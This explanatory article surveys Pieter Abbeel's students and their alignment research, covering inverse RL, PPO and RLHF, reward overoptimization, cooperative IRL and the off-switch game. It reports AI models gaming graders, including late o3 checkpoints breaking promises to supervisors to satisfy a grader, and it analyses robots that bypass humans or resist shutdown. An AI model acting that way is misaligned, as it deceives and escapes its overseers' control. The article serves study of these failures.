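# Pieter Abbeel's students and their influence on AI alignment research

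## The Berkeley lab, its people and its starting ideas

Pieter Abbeel (born 1977) is a Belgian computer scientist who works on robotics and machine learning. He completed his doctorate at Stanford in 2008 as Andrew Ng's first PhD student, then joined the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Robot Learning Lab. The *Pieter Abbeel* page of CITRIS, a University of California research institute, lists him as director of that lab and co-director of the larger Berkeley AI Research Lab. The Robot Learning Lab's members studied how robots can learn skills from experience or from human demonstrations. Several of them later wrote algorithms that companies use to train language models, or worked on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. How much credit the lab deserves for this is hard to judge, because many of these people had other mentors and some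 of the central ideas came from elsewhere.

### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. At each step the system observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action, and is usually a neural network. A driving policy, for instance, takes in the positions of nearby cars and returns a probability for each possible steering move. The reward function is the formula or model that scores the behaviour. It might subtract points for a collision and add a few for keeping to the right-hand lane.

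Most RL research starts from a reward function that somebody has already written. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng doubted that people can usually write one. A good driver balances following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and the choice of lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to put numbers on those trade-offs. They reported that engineers tended to adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. Alignment researchers now use the term reward misspecification for the gap between the reward a designer writes down and what the designer wants, and they worry about it in systems far more capable than Abbeel and Ng's simulated car.

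### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng proposed having an expert demonstrate the task, then inferring the reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. This kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL). Ng and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell had set out the problem in 2000. Abbeel and Ng wrote their paper at Stanford, four years before Abbeel moved to Berkeley.

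They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the current situation, such as "the car is in the right lane" or "the car has just hit another". If φ(s) is the list of features in situation s and w is the list of weights, then

R(s) = w · φ(s).

The designer supplies the features, but only the expert knows the weights, w, and perhaps not consciously. A policy's behaviour can be summarised by a short list of numbers, μ. Each number is the total of one feature over a whole drive, with later moments counted slightly less, averaged over many drives. The policy's expected total reward is w · μ, so two policies with the same μ earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

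A near match is almost as good. If the learner's list lies within a distance ε of the expert's, and the weights have length at most 1, then

|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

The learner can thus come within ε of the expert's reward without anyone finding out what the expert's weights were.

In one of the paper's driving tests, the demonstrator avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, spending about 60% of the time there, 20% in the middle lane, 13% in the left lane and 7% off the road. The learned policy's figures were 60%, 23%, 9% and 8%, with almost no collisions. The distance between the two on the lane and collision features is about 0.05, so no weighting of length 1 on those features could make the learned policy worse by more than that per moment. A passenger who valued only time in the left lane, for example, would find it worse by about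 0.04.

To find such a policy, the algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and learning from it:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature averages.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below ε.
4. Otherwise train a new policy by ordinary RL on the guessed weights, compute its averages, and go back to step 2.

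When the loop ends, at least one of the collected policies scores within ε of the expert under the true weights. A person can look through them and pick one, or the designer can have the system draw one at random at the start of each drive, with probabilities that bring the overall averages close to the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of situations the car might meet. Their formula for the number of demonstrations is cautious. With 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward and 95% confidence, it calls for about 19,000, but in the driving tests they used a single two-minute drive for each style.

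Those driving results were judged by eye, since nobody had specified a true reward to score them against. Abbeel and Ng got firmer evidence from a second experiment, in which they hid rewards in a few regions of a 128-by-128 grid and gave the algorithm demonstrations by an optimal player. The algorithm came close to the player's score with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the player's moves directly.

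Two of the driving styles matter for alignment. One demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policy did the same, colliding at a slightly higher rate than the demonstrator. The method reproduces whatever the demonstrator was trying to do, good or bad. Another demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored everything else. The learned policy copied this perfectly, but the weights behind it penalised the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left, a preference the demonstrator never had. A system can therefore match a demonstrator's behaviour on one road without having the right values, and the wrong weights could make it behave differently from the demonstrator on another road.

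The method also depends on a person choosing the right features. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of those features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the difference. With guided cost learning, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Abbeel later replaced the hand-chosen features with a neural network.

### The noisily rational model

Feature matching is ambiguous because many sets of weights can explain the same behaviour (if every weight is zero, every policy is optimal), and many policies can produce the same feature averages. People also make mistakes, so their behaviour may not be optimal under any sensible reward.

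The standard remedy came from Carnegie Mellon University. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated a demonstration as a random draw in which better options are more likely. In the simplest case, where actions have predictable outcomes,

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path).

In the noisily rational model, a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so they pick better options more often. If a driver has two routes and one is better by a single unit of reward, the odds are e to 1, and the driver takes the better route about 73% of the time. With a gap of three units, the figure rises to 95%. If the routes are equally good, the driver is equally likely to take either. Many later authors multiply the reward by a factor that sets how reliably the person chooses well. With a high factor the person almost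 never errs, and with a factor of zero they choose at random.

The algorithm fits the weights by comparing the average features of the demonstrations with the averages the model predicts. It raises a feature's weight if the feature appears more often in people's paths than the model predicts, lowers it if the feature appears less often, and stops when the averages match. Ziebart and colleagues thus kept Abbeel and Ng's matching condition and its guarantee. They chose the distribution over paths that satisfies this condition with the fewest other assumptions, hence the name "maximum entropy". They applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxi drivers to learn which roads the drivers preferred.

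The assumption about error is strong. It fits a driver who occasionally takes a slightly worse road, but fits badly when the mistake is systematic. If a driver wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, the fitted weights will imply that the driver dislikes bridges. The exponential form nevertheless became common in alignment work, including in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a network learns to predict which of two outputs a person will prefer.

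### Seven members of the lab

The table covers six doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher.

| Person | Tie to Abbeel | Thesis | First post | Most recent known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | Doctoral student, Abbeel sole adviser | *Optimizing Expectations* (2016) | OpenAI, co-founder | Thinking Machines Lab, chief scientist |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student, with Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan as co-advisers | *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) | MIT faculty | MIT faculty |
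| Joshua Achiam | Doctoral student | *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) | OpenAI, from 2017 | Left OpenAI in July 2026 |
| Chelsea Finn | Doctoral student, with Sergey Levine as co-adviser | *Learning to Learn with Gradients* (2018) | Google, then Stanford faculty | Stanford faculty; Physical Intelligence, co-founder |
| Rocky (Yan) Duan | Doctoral student | *Meta Learning for Control* (2017) | OpenAI | Amazon |
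| Jonathan Ho | Doctoral student | *Deep Generative Models* (2020) | Google | Ideogram, co-founder |
| Sergey Levine | Postdoctoral researcher, from 2014 | Stanford thesis under Vladlen Koltun (2014) | Google, then Berkeley faculty | Berkeley faculty; Physical Intelligence, co-founder |

Schulman's tie to Abbeel is the easiest to establish. *Optimizing Expectations* (Schulman, 2016), his thesis, names Abbeel as his adviser, and Abbeel alone chaired the thesis committee, which included Russell. The acknowledgements suggest that the group worked closely together. Levine was one of Schulman's two closest collaborators, and Ho and Duan worked with him on other projects.

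Public lists of Abbeel's students are incomplete. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Pieter Abbeel* entry lists eleven, including Schulman and Achiam, but omits Finn, Hadfield-Menell, Duan and Ho. It also lists Sandy Huang (2019), who worked with Duan and Abbeel on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a trained policy's input that cause it to act badly.

Achiam had the longest career in safety and policy work inside a company. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes him as a student of Abbeel who joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017. In September 2024 he became head of OpenAI's new Mission Alignment team, which was responsible for keeping the company's work in line with its stated aim of benefiting humanity. OpenAI dissolved the team in February 2026 and made him chief futurist, a role without authority over product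 releases. He announced his departure five months later.

### Routes out of the lab

OpenAI was the main route into industry. Schulman helped found it in 2015, before finishing his thesis, and Abbeel joined in 2016. *Deep Reinforcement Learning through Policy Optimization*, a set of tutorial slides by Abbeel and Schulman from that year, gives OpenAI and Berkeley as their joint affiliation. Abbeel still listed both in July 2017 on the slides for a summer-school lecture, *Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Schulman, 2017). Duan also worked at OpenAI in this period.

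Abbeel left OpenAI in October 2017 to start a robotics company, later named Covariant, with Duan and two other students, Peter Chen and Tianhao Zhang. Schulman remained at OpenAI until 2024, and Achiam until 2026. Schulman had joined before Abbeel, his adviser, so the connection did not come from a professor placing students at a company. OpenAI wanted to pursue the lab's style of research, which trained neural-network policies by RL, and people moved in both directions between the lab and the company.

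Russell and colleagues founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, with Abbeel and Dragan among its faculty, and it offered a route into academic alignment research. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $5.6 million over five years. Much of CHAI's early work extended inverse RL from watching an expert to cooperating with a person whose preferences the machine does not know. Hadfield-Menell wrote the first papers in that line with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan. But CHAI was Russell's project, and his work on inverse RL is older than Abbeel's.

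Abbeel has since moved into building large models. He joined Amazon in August 2024, when the company licensed Covariant's technology and hired its founders, and in December 2025 he took charge of Amazon's work on large language models. When Amazon closed its San Francisco AGI site in 2026, GeekWire reported that the company's frontier model research would continue under Abbeel. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model from its Frontier Model Research group (Amazon, 2026). Abbeel also joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in calling for more safety research and stronger government oversight in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*.

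### Kinds of evidence for influence

Supervision is the easiest tie to document but the weakest evidence of where an idea came from. An adviser may supply the central insight, or money, robots and good colleagues. Schulman writes that Abbeel "continually pointed me in the right direction", which is warm but unspecific. He also thanks DeepMind for an internship in 2015. When a student had two or three advisers, as Finn and Hadfield-Menell did, we can't tell from supervision alone how to divide the credit.

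Co-authorship is more specific because it connects Abbeel to a particular piece of work, but it does not show who contributed what. Machine-learning papers often list the professor who runs the group as an author, and the CHAI papers list three professors.

The best evidence of an idea's influence is later work that depends on it rather than just mentioning it. Ziebart and colleagues' work qualifies because their algorithm keeps the feature-matching condition. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of alignment ideas, also qualifies. It compares a proposal for training AI systems with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm part by part: one component learns to tell the human from every policy found so far, and another searches for a policy that passes as the human.

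Evidence of this kind can also count against the lab. Levine was working on inverse RL, and building on Abbeel's research, about four years before he arrived in Berkeley. In 2010, while at Stanford, he published *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with Popović and Koltun, which tested their method against Abbeel and Ng's on simulated highway driving. His interest in inverse RL can be credited partly to Abbeel's paper, but not to the Berkeley lab.

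## John Schulman: from robot control to training chatbots

John Schulman's best-known reinforcement learning algorithms control how far a policy changes after each round of practice. He first worked on this problem in Abbeel's lab, with simulated robots learning to hop and walk. OpenAI later used this work to train language models to follow instructions.

### Why large updates fail

Schulman's algorithms are policy gradient methods. The system acts for a while under its current policy, and the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more reward it led to than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. It then adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

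These estimates hold only near the policy that produced the data. Suppose a walking robot goes slightly faster when it leans forward. The data support leaning a little more, but if the update makes the robot lean much more, it falls over and ends up in positions the old policy never visited. The next batch of data comes from a robot lying on the ground and contains little about walking. An RL policy generates its own training data, so one bad update can spoil the updates that follow, whereas a bad update in supervised learning leaves the data intact.

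### Trust region policy optimization

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a limit on each change. All five authors, including Abbeel, were at Berkeley. At each update, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) looks for the new policy that solves this problem:

maximise the average of [π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] × A(s, a)

subject to: average KL(π_old, π_new) ≤ δ

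Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and A is the advantage. The ratio is 1 if the action is as likely as before and 2 if it is twice as likely, so the objective increases when probability shifts towards good actions. The second line, the trust region, caps the KL divergence at δ. This divergence measures how far the new policy's choices are from the old one's. Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01 in their robot experiments, so a policy that chose evenly between two actions could move to about 57:43 in one update.

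The theory behind the limit came from Sham Kakade and John Langford. In 2002 they proved a lower bound on the performance of a new policy that mixes the old one with an improved one. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any policy that chooses its actions with some probability:

true reward of new policy ≥ estimated reward − C × (largest KL in any situation)

C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

A_max is the largest advantage, and γ is the discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update can never make the policy worse. But with γ = 0.99, C is almost 40,000 times A_max, so the guaranteed steps are tiny. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty on the largest KL with a fixed limit on the average KL. They also ignored errors in the estimated advantages. The proof therefore applies only to an idealised algorithm,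 and the evidence that the practical one works comes from experiments.

In those experiments TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. Kakade's natural policy gradient, the most similar method, uses a fixed step size instead of a fixed limit on KL. It worked on the easier tasks but never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. TRPO's results on Atari games were mixed. On Breakout, its two versions scored 11 and 34, compared with 168 for an earlier method called deep Q-learning.

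Other researchers had limited policy changes before 2015. In the same lab, Levine and Abbeel had used a KL limit in 2014 for a different purpose, to keep a policy within the range where their learned model of a robot's physics was reliable. Schulman also worked on generalized advantage estimation. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) describes this method, which blends short-range and long-range estimates of an action's advantage to reduce noise.

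### Proximal policy optimization

TRPO is awkward to implement and does not work with some common network designs, such as one network that both chooses actions and predicts rewards. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simpler way to discourage large changes. All five authors worked at OpenAI. Abbeel was not one of them, but they thanked his students Rocky Duan and Peter Chen for comments.

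Proximal policy optimization (PPO) drops the separate KL limit and changes the objective. If r is the ratio of new to old probability for an action, PPO maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces r with the nearest value inside the allowed range, which is 0.8 to 1.2 when ε = 0.2. Suppose the update so far has made some action 1.5 times as likely as it was when the system collected the data.

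- If the advantage is +1, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. Making the action still more likely leaves the objective at 1.2, so the incentive to go further vanishes.
- If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the minimum is −1.5. Making the action less likely raises the objective, so the correction continues.

PPO thus excludes gains from moving outside the range but includes losses in full. A ratio can still leave the range, because all the actions share one network and an update meant for one action can push another's ratio past 1.2.

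Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy became far worse than random. The clip with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over the whole of training in 30, but ACER, a more complicated method, had the higher final score in 28. PPO's main attraction was that a programmer could add it to an existing policy gradient program by changing a few lines.

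### Learning the reward from comparisons

TRPO and PPO both need a reward, and nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people's judgements instead. They worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and none came from Abbeel's lab. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked better. A network then learned to give each clip a score, R, that fitted those choices:

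P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the noisily rational model with two options. Christiano and colleagues traced it to Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons, which is much older than inverse RL. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a person can make a mistake even when one clip is obviously better.

They trained the simulated robots with TRPO and the Atari players with A2C. With about an hour of human feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward. They thought any RL algorithm suited to the task could do the training, so TRPO was replaceable, but they preferred policy gradient methods because the learned reward keeps changing as people give more answers.

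*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to text, using PPO to train OpenAI's GPT-2. After training with 5,000 human comparisons, the model could continue stories in a chosen style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising went less well, as the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries again in 2020.

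Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied it to general requests from OpenAI's customers. They called the resulting models InstructGPT and trained them in three steps:

1. Labellers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these demonstrations.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of a set of prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences.
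3. PPO trained the model from step 1 to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

In step 3 the policy π maximises, for prompts x and responses y, the average of

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ]

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the model produced in step 1, and on average it equals β times the KL divergence between the two models. If β is 0.1, a response that training has made ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on responses like those of the early models, and its scores become unreliable on very different text. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed some ordinary text prediction into the training so that the model would not lose skills it already had.

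The KL penalty always compares the policy with the starting model, whereas PPO's clip compares it with the version that produced the latest batch of responses. With the clip alone, the policy can still end up far from the starting model after many updates.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Some of this gain came from the demonstrations. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a model trained on demonstrations alone, which better measures what the reward model and PPO added together. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these are the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

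Most of this recipe came from outside the lab. By 2012, Akrour and colleagues and, separately, Wilson and colleagues had learned rewards from comparisons on small problems. Christiano and colleagues then made the idea work with deep networks. Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from research on music and dialogue by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. On the reward side, the nearest link to the lab is cooperative inverse RL, which Hadfield-Menell and his advisers proposed in 2016. Christiano and colleagues described their set-up as a possible special case of it. The lab's main contribution, through Schulman, was a reliable way to train the policy.

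Schulman's role at OpenAI was larger than the author lists suggest. He is eleventh of 20 authors on the InstructGPT paper and not among its primary authors. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, introduced him as having led the RLHF work that resulted in ChatGPT.

### Too much optimisation

Schulman also helped measure how this method fails. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as a policy is optimised further against a reward model. Human judges would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a policy against each one, and evaluated the results with the gold model.

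The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For RL, a simple formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at some distance and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies trained against them could move further from the starting policy before getting worse. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall without RL, when they generated many responses and kept the one with the highest score, so PPO was not the cause.

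They also tested the KL penalty, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The policy stayed closer to its starting point, but it scored no better at any given distance. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty in the RLHF objective limits the damage from a flawed reward model without making the reward model harder to exploit.

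The gold model stands in for people, so the experiment cannot show where people's ratings differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues also did not settle how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, a question that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses. They thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that their formulas might not hold for systems that could.

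### After PPO

Researchers have since changed both the optimiser and the source of the reward. The best-known variant of PPO is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. PPO normally trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and uses its predictions to calculate advantages. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio from Schulman's PPO formula. Researchers are also still studying the trust region, and *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026) proposes a new kind based on overlap.

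Direct preference optimization, which Finn helped develop at Stanford, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model or an RL loop, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits methods of this kind when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

For coding and mathematics, developers often replace the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as running a program's tests. Tests are harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences, but a model can still learn to aim at whatever the tests reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of one RL run.

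A model that acts on what its grader (the automatic process that scores its outputs) rewards behaves just like a model that acts on what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

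| Saved version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, although it looks very honest in the right-hand column. The same trend appeared with harmless choices of coding style. Over the run, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, while its choices between users and developers changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

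The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the trend was weak on some of the coding tests. It still bears directly on the warning from Gao and colleagues, whose policies drifted into responses that the reward model misjudged. The late o3 versions sometimes reasoned explicitly about what a grader would accept, and a better optimiser does not discourage this.

### Schulman since 2024

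Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He stayed about six months. In February 2025 he joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and became its chief scientist. The company's fine-tuning service, Tinker, has been of some use to alignment researchers. Højmark and colleagues, for example, used it to build models with known loyalties so they could test their method on them.

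He has also contributed to research on the written rules that companies use to shape their models' behaviour. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) lists him as fourth of five authors, affiliated with Thinking Machines Lab. Jifan Zhang, the first author, was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and two others worked at Anthropic. The paper is better evidence of Schulman's continued interest in alignment than of a research programme of his own.

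Zhang and colleagues generated more than 400,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user wants a punchy paragraph for a board meeting saying, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve costs. The researchers put the requests to 12 models and measured how strongly each response favoured either value. Three AI judges then checked whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. All five failed to follow it in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Many of these cases involved principles that conflict or can be read in more than one way, so reward misspecification can begin in the written rules, before anyone trains a reward model. The judges often disagreed about what the rules meant, which makes the exact percentages uncertain but also supports the view that the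 rules are ambiguous.

Schulman's recent public comments on self-improving AI stress bottlenecks. In the September 2026 discussion, Patel asked his guests to imagine that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036, and to give the most likely technical reason. Schulman answered that people still have many advantages over models, and that progress is held up wherever a model has poor judgement or cannot check its own work well enough. He said a new model amazes people and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so", and that this cycle might repeat more often than expected. He was answering Patel's hypothetical, not predicting that progress will stall. But he also said that although a model writes far more code than a person, it does not make a researcher 100 times as productive, and that this prevents explosive growth for now.

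## Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Joshua Achiam: two answers to a badly specified reward

Schulman's algorithms train a policy to earn more reward, whether or not the reward is correct. Two other students in Abbeel's lab worked on what to do when it is wrong. Dylan Hadfield-Menell treated the written reward as evidence about what people want, which leaves the system unsure what they want and gives it a reason to keep learning. Joshua Achiam kept the reward and added explicit limits on behaviour.

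### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues described two problems with using ordinary inverse RL to align a robot. First, if a person wants coffee, a robot that adopts their reward will try to get coffee for itself rather than for them. Second, an expert who simply does the task is often a poor teacher.

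Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot share a reward determined by the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ, the numbers that describe those preferences. The robot always tries to maximize the shared reward. It starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

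In one of their examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips. A robot that started with no assumption about which item the human prefers, and treated this as expert behaviour, would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

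Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that expert demonstration is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot's learning method assumes it. They also showed that apprenticeship learning, which Abbeel worked on early in his career, is a special case of their game, with a learning phase followed by a phase in which the robot acts alone.

### The off-switch game

The same four authors then asked, in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

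Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which value is correct.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting is only better if the human's choice depends on the action's value. If the switch operated at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

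People also make mistakes. If the human errs with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

Once e passes about 0.43, the robot does better to switch itself off than to wait. A more confident robot tolerates less error. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so it bypasses the human once e passes about 0.18. If it is certain that the action is good, it bypasses the human whenever there is any chance of human error.

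"The Off-Switch Game" uses the noisily rational model, in which people err less when more is at stake. With a moderate amount of noise (β = 10 in the paper's formula), the human wrongly blocks the +10 action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action only 12% of the time, and waiting for the human's decision is still worth about 3.4. Some people should not have the off switch at all, such as, in the paper's example, a toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car.

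A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more but is less useful, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose among. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

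### When the robot's model is wrong

These results depend on the robot reasoning correctly about its own uncertainty. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built small games in which it does not. In one, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot then expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever it believes about θ, so it ignores orders to take the safe action or shut down. In 5% of all games, the human loses 50 as a result. Averaged over all games, that is a loss of 2.5, which the other games can't offset because no outcome is worth more than 2.

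Programmers can restore a positive average, 0.9, by hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown command. The human orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does something else. But the failure returns if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey argued that an off switch is for when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on an error-free reward model. Carey instead proposed a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

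Hadfield-Menell had already worked on a partial safeguard with Smitha Milli and others. Their robot obeys during a trial period while checking how well its model predicts the person's orders, and it keeps obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey replied that a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one could predict the orders perfectly, pass the check and then choose the bad action every time.

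In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) questioned a different assumption, that the human knows everything the robot knows. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a person's files. The person knows which operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

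| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to approve only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So in the best joint plan, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also showed that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. But if the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss.

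Bypassing the person does no harm in this example because both sides share the same payoff. Carey's objection makes bypassing the person more worrying, because someone who sees only that the assistant did not ask can't tell whether the assistant had better information or a faulty reward.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to rewards that a designer has written down. In its example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, without considering that it might encounter lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through lava, because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

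Their robot assumes only that Alice's reward leads to good behaviour in the places where she tested it. If w is a candidate for the weights that Alice really has in mind, the robot calculates

P(w | Alice's reward, test maps) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ) / Z(w).

Here φ lists the average features of the behaviour that Alice's reward produces on her test maps. Abbeel and Ng summarized a driver's behaviour in the same kind of way. P(w) is the robot's belief before it sees her reward, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Z(w) corrects for candidates that would score every behaviour highly.

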